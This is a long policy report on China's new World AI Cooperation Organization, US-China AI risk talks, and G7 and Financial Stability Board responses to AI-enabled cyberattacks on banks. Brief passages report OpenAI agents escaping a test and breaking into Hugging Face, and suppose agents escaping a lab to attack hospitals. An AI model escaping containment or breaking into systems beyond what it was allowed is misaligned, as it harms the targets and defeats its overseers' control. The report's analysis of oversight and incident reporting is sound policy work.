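Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). On the eve of the 2026 conference, governments signed the agreement to create it.

The official account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), says that 29 countries signed the founding agreement and became founding members. Some reports said that 28 countries had formed partnerships with China. The smaller number probably leaves out China itself, since the regional totals in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, come to 28 without it.

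Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

The agreement required ratification after signing, and China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running.

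The founders of China's AI organisation include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also two of the world's largest democracies, Brazil and Indonesia. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows a Brazilian minister at the signing. No major Western democracy has joined, though China did not formally exclude them, since Foreign Minister Wang Yi had welcomed all parties a month earlier (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

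The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

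### Affordable AI and a voice for poorer countries

Xi Jinping presented the organisation at the conference as an answer to the call of the global South, according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which is only about a thousand a year for countries with several billion people. He also offered cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states.

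The larger attraction is cheap open-weight models, which China offers to everyone. A government that downloads one can adapt it to local languages and run it on its own computers, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Capelouto found that the loss of Fable had made this argument more persuasive to officials looking for alternatives to American technology.

The US State Department told Capelouto that Chinese partnerships lead to poor technical standards and dependence on Chinese infrastructure. Many officials he met were also wary of models whose makers don't disclose their training data and whose answers can follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan. Users who have the weights can correct some of this if they notice the problem and have the skills.

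Future models may also be less open. In July, news reports said China was considering restricting exports of its best models, and in October China published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so countries could keep the models they have. However, they have no guarantee of getting the next ones.

The second benefit is a say in the rules. Poorer countries have little influence over American AI companies or the G7, and WAICO offers them a seat where governments will discuss standards. How much influence that seat gives them depends on whether they can outvote or refuse China, which hosts the organisation and builds the models.

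*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of China's aims. In one, WAICO is a rival institution meant to set standards before the United Nations can. In the other, it complements the UN, which also wants to help poorer countries with skills and computing power. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation would do. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers, which would require little of them and let them see the standards early.

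### Little attention to accidents

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that members must ratify |
| Who can join | Countries that Washington finds useful and trusts | Any country, according to China |
| Main benefits | Investment, safer supplies, hoped-for access to American technology | Training, open models, a say in standards |
| Penalties for members | None | None announced |
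| Safety | Protects technology from theft and disruption | A stated aim, with no model tests announced |

Members of Pax Silica worry more about who can steal or block a technology than about what it might do by itself. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement on AI that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

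At the Shanghai conference, Xi spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and one leading safety researcher joked that he could have written the remarks himself. Graylin and colleagues found less concern below the top leadership. Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information, and companies treat it as obeying the rules. Few laboratories gave priority to the danger of losing control of AI, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several people at the conference supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the IAEA's nuclear inspections. WAICO could promote such a standard among countries that use Chinese models, but it would have to include one in its first programme.

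### Countries that deal with both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It borders China and Russia and exports uranium and other minerals, so it has good reason to keep every customer. Neither group has punished it for joining the other.

Other countries deal with both sides without joining both groups. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is relatively relaxed about using Chinese models, according to Capelouto. Tanzania has signed the WAICO agreement, and Chinese firms built its national fibre network, but the head of its technology commission thinks American AI is still ahead. He is developing a national system that start-ups can combine with American or Chinese models.

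Belonging to both groups is easy while neither requires much of its members. It would become harder if Pax Silica required members to keep sensitive technology away from China. The San Francisco Declaration was the first step in that direction, and Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed it.

Pax Silica's members control much of the supply of chips, which they could withhold from developers that ignored a safety agreement's rules. But this would change a developer's behaviour only if obeying the rules restored its access. The United States restricts China's access to chips largely to stay ahead, so a Chinese laboratory can't regain access by testing its models more carefully. Chinese contacts told Graylin that the restrictions make testing worse, because laboratories short of computing power cut corners. The contacts have an interest in saying so, but Washington could test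 this claim by offering to relax a few restrictions in return for shared safety tests.

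## The United States and China: talks between rivals on AI risk

The United States and China have opposing political systems, and together they hold about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations panel. Their talks are the clearest test of whether governments can cooperate on shared interests alone. By early December 2026, the two had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious accidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

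### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it. The promise was easy to make because neither side was known to want a machine to make that decision, and they included no way to verify it. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second session of the talks never took place, according to Fudan University's analysis *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

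Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's official account of the summit explicitly mentioned their rivalry over technology. But on the way home Trump said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to start government talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who had earlier spoken of "a step change in the power of one large language model", took charge of the American side. A greater sense of danger probably explains the revival better than values do, since the two political systems were as far apart as before.

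The Washington summit took place on 24 September 2026, during a state visit by Xi. Officials had discussed AI during trade consultations just beforehand (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The two governments' statements on the summit's results, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

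The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese statement still uses the term "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the two accounts differed on something more important.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
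|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (Washington) | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November | The same, with the next exchange in November |
| Serious incidents (Washington) | A communication channel | The same |
| Military use (Shenzhen) | Humans must take part in AI's military decisions | AI must always stay under human control; no mention of the military |

Bessent gave the American version of the military pledge after the trip, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). The Chinese version, in the official news agency's report carried by *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says only that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for human control. *Trump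 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The words "major" and "involve" can be read loosely, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is still involved.

The incident channel is firmer because both governments announced it, but they have published few details. In September it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would report (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there, but neither Xinhua's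 report nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

### Risks that both governments want to reduce

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article published by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, lists four dangers that worry officials in very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI systems that their operators can't control.

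The two governments' interests overlap most on biological weapons and loss of control. An epidemic started by a terrorist group would reach both countries, and neither government would gain from an AI system that nobody could stop. Their interests overlap only partly on infrastructure, because both want to protect their power grids from criminals but each may also want to be able to attack the other's. They would find it hardest to agree on manipulation, because the Chinese government censors political speech and the Trump administration objects to rules on misinformation.

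Bessent's first proposal fits this pattern. In May he said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Fudan's analysis, this shifted the talks from what the two states might do to each other to a threat they share. After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)).

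The GCSP article also finds that rules written separately in several countries ask developers for similar things.

| Rules | Before release | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese frameworks, from Shanghai AI Lab and a national standards committee | Test for extreme risks | Report serious incidents quickly |
| California and New York laws | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risks | Tell the state, in New York within about 72 hours |
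| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | Report serious incidents |
| The policy of G42, an Emirati AI company | Examine a model more closely as its abilities pass set thresholds | Disclose the problem and refer it upwards |

The similarity matters less than it may seem, because the American rules in the table are state laws and Shanghai AI Lab's framework does not bind other Chinese companies. The US federal government, which conducts the talks with China, asks developers only for voluntary early access to their models. Negotiators could still borrow a definition of a dangerous model or a reportable accident from these texts.

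Several of the rules also draw the line in nearly the same place. South Korea's law, the Chinese standards committee and a draft bill in the US Congress all single out models whose training took roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. An H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. Reaching the threshold would therefore take

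10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one chip,

or about 39 days on 75,000 chips. In May, Washington reportedly allowed each of about ten Chinese companies to buy up to that many.

### Chips, copied models and weapons

Under American rules from January 2026, the US government takes a share of the revenue from those sales, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan's analysis, this made China worry about tampering and hidden "backdoors", and by late May Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips.

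On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A safety dialogue can't easily settle this dispute, because the same chips can train a safer model, a more profitable one or a military one.

The second conflict is over distillation, a technique in which a developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost, but may lack its safeguards. In a memorandum this spring, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models this way. Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence of it, according to Asia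 Times (2026). If American officials think Chinese companies are stealing from American ones, they will be reluctant to show Chinese testers how American models work.

Both countries' armed forces also want AI. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. A government that sees its lead as a defence has little reason to accept limits that might reduce that lead.

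### The case against talking, and the replies

Each side has reason to suspect that the other wants to use the talks to slow it down. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued in July that Washington wanted worldwide rules that would lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage. Americans can argue that China is behind and would gain from anything that held back the leader. Bessent said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead.

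So far there is little basis for either suspicion, because the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The objection would matter more if the two governments began to negotiate limits.

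Chen also predicted that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious after the November elections. He was mostly right about the clauses, and the new chip controls came less than two weeks after the vote. But he underestimated the incident channel, which could be useful even without penalties.

The difficulty of verification is a better reason to doubt larger promises. Suppose the two countries agreed to stop training models above a certain size. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work on the same chips, in data centres that both governments want to keep secret. A monitoring device in each chip might help, but China already fears what American testers could do to an H200. The military pledge is even harder to check. Inspectors can count missile silos in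 satellite images, but the images can't show whether a person or a program picks the targets, and a software update could change that overnight. In the earlier model of cooperation, the chance of catching a cheat would be close to zero.

An incident channel needs much less trust. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into American hospitals, a warning that listed the agents' methods and network addresses would help the hospitals block them. American experts could check the information at once. The warning would also make Washington less likely to mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. The United States similarly used its hotline to Moscow during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship.

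But a channel works only if officials use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. A government may also want to hide an embarrassing accident, or to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Agreeing in advance on what to report would make silence harder to excuse. The GCSP article suggests a list that includes stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems and serious loss of control, with a deadline of about 72 hours. That deadline is reasonable for a first investigation but far too slow for a warning about agents that are still spreading.

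Another objection is that safety research can make models more capable. Training with human feedback, for instance, made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them useful enough to sell. Tests meant to find the most dangerous thing a model can do may also show its developer how to get better performance from it. If an American laboratory taught a Chinese one to control its agents better, it could also help the Chinese laboratory sell those agents or put them in weapons.

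This is a reason to choose subjects carefully, and some exchanges would reveal very little. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could begin by running the same public test on the same open-weight model, so that each could check the other's results.

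A country sometimes gains when its rival's technology becomes safer. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

According to the GCSP article, cooperation on aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps and grew from there. Cooperation on AI may not grow in the same way. The Geneva talks of 2024 were also narrow, and they stopped after one session when the American government changed. The new channel depends heavily on a good relationship between two leaders, so officials would do well to give it permanent staff and regular drills before either leader leaves office.

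### What two governments can't settle alone

Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists is hard to reconcile with China's practice of releasing open-weight models. American companies also release some models this way, as does France's Mistral. The two governments could agree to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models, but a developer in a third country could still publish its own.

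Other governments also control things that the two countries need. Taiwan, for instance, has the chip factories but takes no part in the talks. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan at the same meeting as AI, and Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua. Nothing suggests that the leaders traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. But when they negotiate over both, Taiwan can't know what they might offer each other.

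Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, and they would suffer from a global AI disaster without having had a say in how much risk the two governments accepted. Trump has shown little interest in giving them a say. He told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). In May, Bessent said he wanted to build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Doing so would add to the grievance Paikin and Mahbubani describe over who writes the rules.

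Admitting every country from the start would probably have prevented even the modest agreements of September. The two governments could still pass warnings on to any country in danger and let others join the channel once it works. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the other members could ask them to do both.

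## AI-enabled attacks on banks: one risk, two kinds of group

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them with little human help. The company thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners. Canada's bank regulator soon warned that Mythos could find flaws, combine them and exploit them "at machine speed", according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. In mid-May the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and another regulator said that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost (Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

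Until then, finding out whether a model could hack had mostly been a job for AI companies and safety institutes, but now central banks needed to know too. Attacks can also happen without a criminal. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a similar accident could hit a company that processes payments.

The G7 and the Financial Stability Board both addressed the risk of AI-enabled attacks on banks. China belongs to the Board but not to the G7, so we can compare how the two kinds of group handled the same risk.

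### From a software flaw to a run on banks

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that AI's hacking ability was her most immediate worry about financial stability. She was mainly concerned that an attack could disrupt many firms at once.

Banks buy much of their software and computing from the same few suppliers. Suppose each of five banks has a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in any month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five go down in the same month is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the only cause is a flaw in software they all use, the chance is one in a hundred.

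When a supplier learns of a flaw in its software, it writes a patch. But publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI makes that comparison faster and also finds more flaws, so banks have more patches to install and less time to test them.

Installing a patch without enough testing is risky too. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* gives a later example, a Google Cloud failure in London. It disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, and affected several other firms.

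An outage at one bank can block payments at others. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million today, and B owes bank C the same amount. B has only $2 million in cash because it expects A's payment. If A's computers are down, B can't pay C the other $8 million, even though nobody attacked B. C can't easily tell whether B has a technical problem or is running out of money, so it may hold back its own payments, as banks did after Herstatt closed in 1974.

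Finally, customers may lose confidence. People who couldn't reach their money for two days may withdraw it when the bank reopens, and customers of other banks may withdraw theirs as a precaution. The International Monetary Fund warned in October that an AI-enabled attack could shake market confidence as well as damage balance sheets, according to The Business Index's *G7 Will Rehearse AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). The capital the Basel Committee requires gives limited protection because it absorbs losses but doesn't restore a bank's computer systems.

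Breeden therefore asked what the equivalent of deposit insurance would be for a cyberattack. One possibility is for a bank to take over another's basic services during an outage, as in a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022. Banks could also keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild important systems quickly from "bare metal" (empty machines). Banks would rather not pay for any of these, especially if their foreign competitors don't have to.

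### The G7's experts and the Bangkok meeting

The G7 already had a group for this subject, the Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors. In a statement on AI, the group encouraged governments to watch for new risks and work with companies (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025), but it did not issue guidance (MLex, *G7 warns finance ministers, central banks of AI cyber risks, opportunities*, 2025).

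On 18 May 2026 the group completed an exercise in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators responded to a simulated attack on all the G7 countries. The group held a similar exercise in 2024 and has adopted a plan to hold them more often. The account by the U.S. Treasury (2026) does not mention AI, so the exercise was probably a rehearsal for cyberattacks in general.

The G7 finance ministers were meeting in Paris that day. They said in their communiqué (G7, 2026) that the experts were mapping AI's risks to cybersecurity and would share more information "where appropriate". Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, attributed the decision to recent models "such as Mythos", according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of the G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

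A month later at Évian, the G7 leaders asked the same experts to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". The ministers had used the same words in May to describe work already under way, so the leaders' request mainly added political support. The leaders also asked the ministers to discuss AI with technology companies as well as banks and regulators, and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies, but set no deadline for any of this.

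The finance ministers and central bank governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October. Accounts of what they decided differ:

- The French presidency's summary said that they had "discussed" the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*.
- Katayama said on 16 October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis without touching real systems (EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026)).
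- Some reports went further. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, wrote that ministers had signed off on the drills, and Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, citing Reuters, described them as decided.

Katayama represents a member government, so the plan is probably real. But the official summary confirms only a discussion, and officials had not announced a date by 17 October. France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026 and the United States takes over, so the Americans may have to organise the exercises. New hosts often drop their predecessors' projects, but the Treasury said in May that it wanted to deepen the expert group's work during the American presidency.

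The G7's digital ministers took up the subject separately in an online meeting on 20 October. The chair's statement on frontier AI security included a high-level expert group as an option, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. If the members create such a group, it could bring together the people who test models and those who protect banks.

### The Financial Stability Board's warnings

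The Board was slower to treat Mythos as a threat. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, said in April that the model posed major cybersecurity risks, but he was speaking as governor of the Bank of England. In his letter to the G20 that month, he named government bonds, asset prices and private credit as the areas to watch most closely (Mondo Visione's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026)).

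In a letter dated 28 August, Bailey put frontier AI's effect on cyber risk first among the technology's dangers to finance. He wrote that AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks, and that "AI will not respect national borders". He also argued that differences between countries' laws, defences and ability to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). A poorly defended bank in one country can give attackers a way into a payment system that other countries also use.

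Bailey wanted governments to support the safe release of models everywhere, and banks to find and patch flaws faster. He also wanted banks to be able to rebuild important systems and data from bare metal, according to *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Breeden had raised this only as a question two months earlier. Bailey also told banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026).

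The letter's summary contains no deadlines. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". That is a serious limit, because financial regulators can require a bank to keep backup systems but mostly can't tell an AI company when to release a model.

The G20's finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, three days after the date on the letter. China objected to the paragraphs on imbalances and some others, but accepted the passages on AI. In those passages, the ministers recognised possible risks to finance and said they looked forward to the Board's advice on using AI responsibly (G20, 2026). So the United States and China could agree on AI in finance while quarrelling about trade, although the passages required very little of either country.

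That advice was the Board's only AI work with a deadline. The Board published a draft on 10 June, after an accelerated process led by an official from Singapore's central bank, and wanted the final version ready for the G20 before the end of the year (RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026)). The Board finished the advice by 12 October, when Bailey wrote to the G20 again. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe adoption of AI will stay on the Board's agenda next year.

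The advice is mainly about how banks should use AI themselves. None of the other reports Bailey sent in October was specifically about attacks using AI, although six weeks earlier he had called cyber risk the most immediate concern.

| | G7 finance officials | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| First collective response to Mythos | May: more information sharing among experts | August: warning about cyber risk |
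| Reach | G7 countries and the EU | 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China, and contacts with about 70 more |
| Finished in 2026 | A cyberattack exercise, apparently not specific to AI | Voluntary practices for using AI |
| Planned next | Tabletop exercises on AI, with no announced date | More work on safe adoption |

The G7 responded faster, helped by an existing expert group, but the Board was better at finishing a document on time. Neither has yet published a common standard for surviving an AI-enabled attack, such as a time limit for banks to restore payments.

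### Keep the flaw secret, but spread the patch

Until a supplier has fixed a flaw, each extra person who knows about it makes a leak more likely. Suppose each country's officials have a 1 percent chance of leaking the flaw before the patch is ready. With n countries, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 7 percent for seven countries and 21 percent for the Board's 24. If the Board's 70 or so outside contacts also knew, the chance would be 61 percent.

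It matters who the members are as well as how many there are, because a government may want to exploit the flaw. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. American officials would therefore be foolish to give Chinese officials the details of an unpatched flaw in a payment system, and Chinese officials have the same reason to distrust Americans.

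Sharing political values doesn't remove this problem. The US National Security Agency put America's allies at risk too when it kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so it could use the flaw for spying. The agency lost control of its hacking tool, which strangers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

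WannaCry also shows why a patch needs to reach many more people than knew about the original flaw. Once a supplier releases the patch, attackers everywhere can start working out what it fixes, so a bank that hears about it a week late is in danger during that week, as is anyone whose payments it handles. A G7 warning could reach banks in New York and Tokyo quickly but miss those in Shanghai, Mumbai and São Paulo.

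The two groups could therefore divide the work by time. Before a patch is ready, the supplier and the few authorities that must protect the systems at risk would know the details of the flaw. On the day of release, the Board could alert all its members and regional contacts, telling them how urgent the patch is without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Central banks could also agree in advance on whom to call and how to delay payments safely if several banks go down together.

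Most of that wider work doesn't require sharing secrets. Chinese officials could join an exercise about a blocked payment between Shanghai and London without learning anything about Britain's unpatched software. Including them in at least one of the G7's planned exercises would make the exercises more realistic, since a large attack is unlikely to affect only G7 banks. The public documents from both groups call for sharing information but don't say whether this includes details of unpatched flaws.

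### Who had the models

Banks can use a model like Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does, so access became part of their defence. Anthropic's first partners were mostly American technology companies and included one large American bank, JPMorgan Chase. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version. Breeden said in June that global software companies and important British financial institutions were using "the latest models". She didn't name the institutions or the models, or say that the Bank of England had access, though she wanted central banks to draw on AI security institutes' tests.

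The US government's licence requirement then cut foreigners off from Mythos 5, a newer version, for 18 days in June. Approved American institutions regained access first. The G7 leaders called for more information sharing during this period but did not mention access.

The damage depended on whose software had the flaw. If an American company used Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a product that banks everywhere buy, a French bank could install the patch without access to the model. But large banks also run old programs they wrote themselves, which no outside supplier will check. To check those, a French bank that lost access had to use a weaker model or wait.

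Experts who can't use the same model also find it harder to compare results, and a government that has lost access once has a reason to build its own tools. In her speech, Breeden called for more cooperation through the G7 and the Board, but also for stronger AI capabilities at home.

Chinese banks had less chance of access from the start, because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies. But they may soon get something similar. Breeden cited an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that held for Mythos, models with roughly its April abilities would become freely available to criminals, as well as to banks without access, between August and December 2026.

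Restricting Mythos therefore allowed a few months for repairs. A Chinese bank that runs the same American database as a British one benefits from those months only if it gets the patch and installs it in time. British regulators have good reason to want the Chinese bank to do so, because the two banks may owe each other money.
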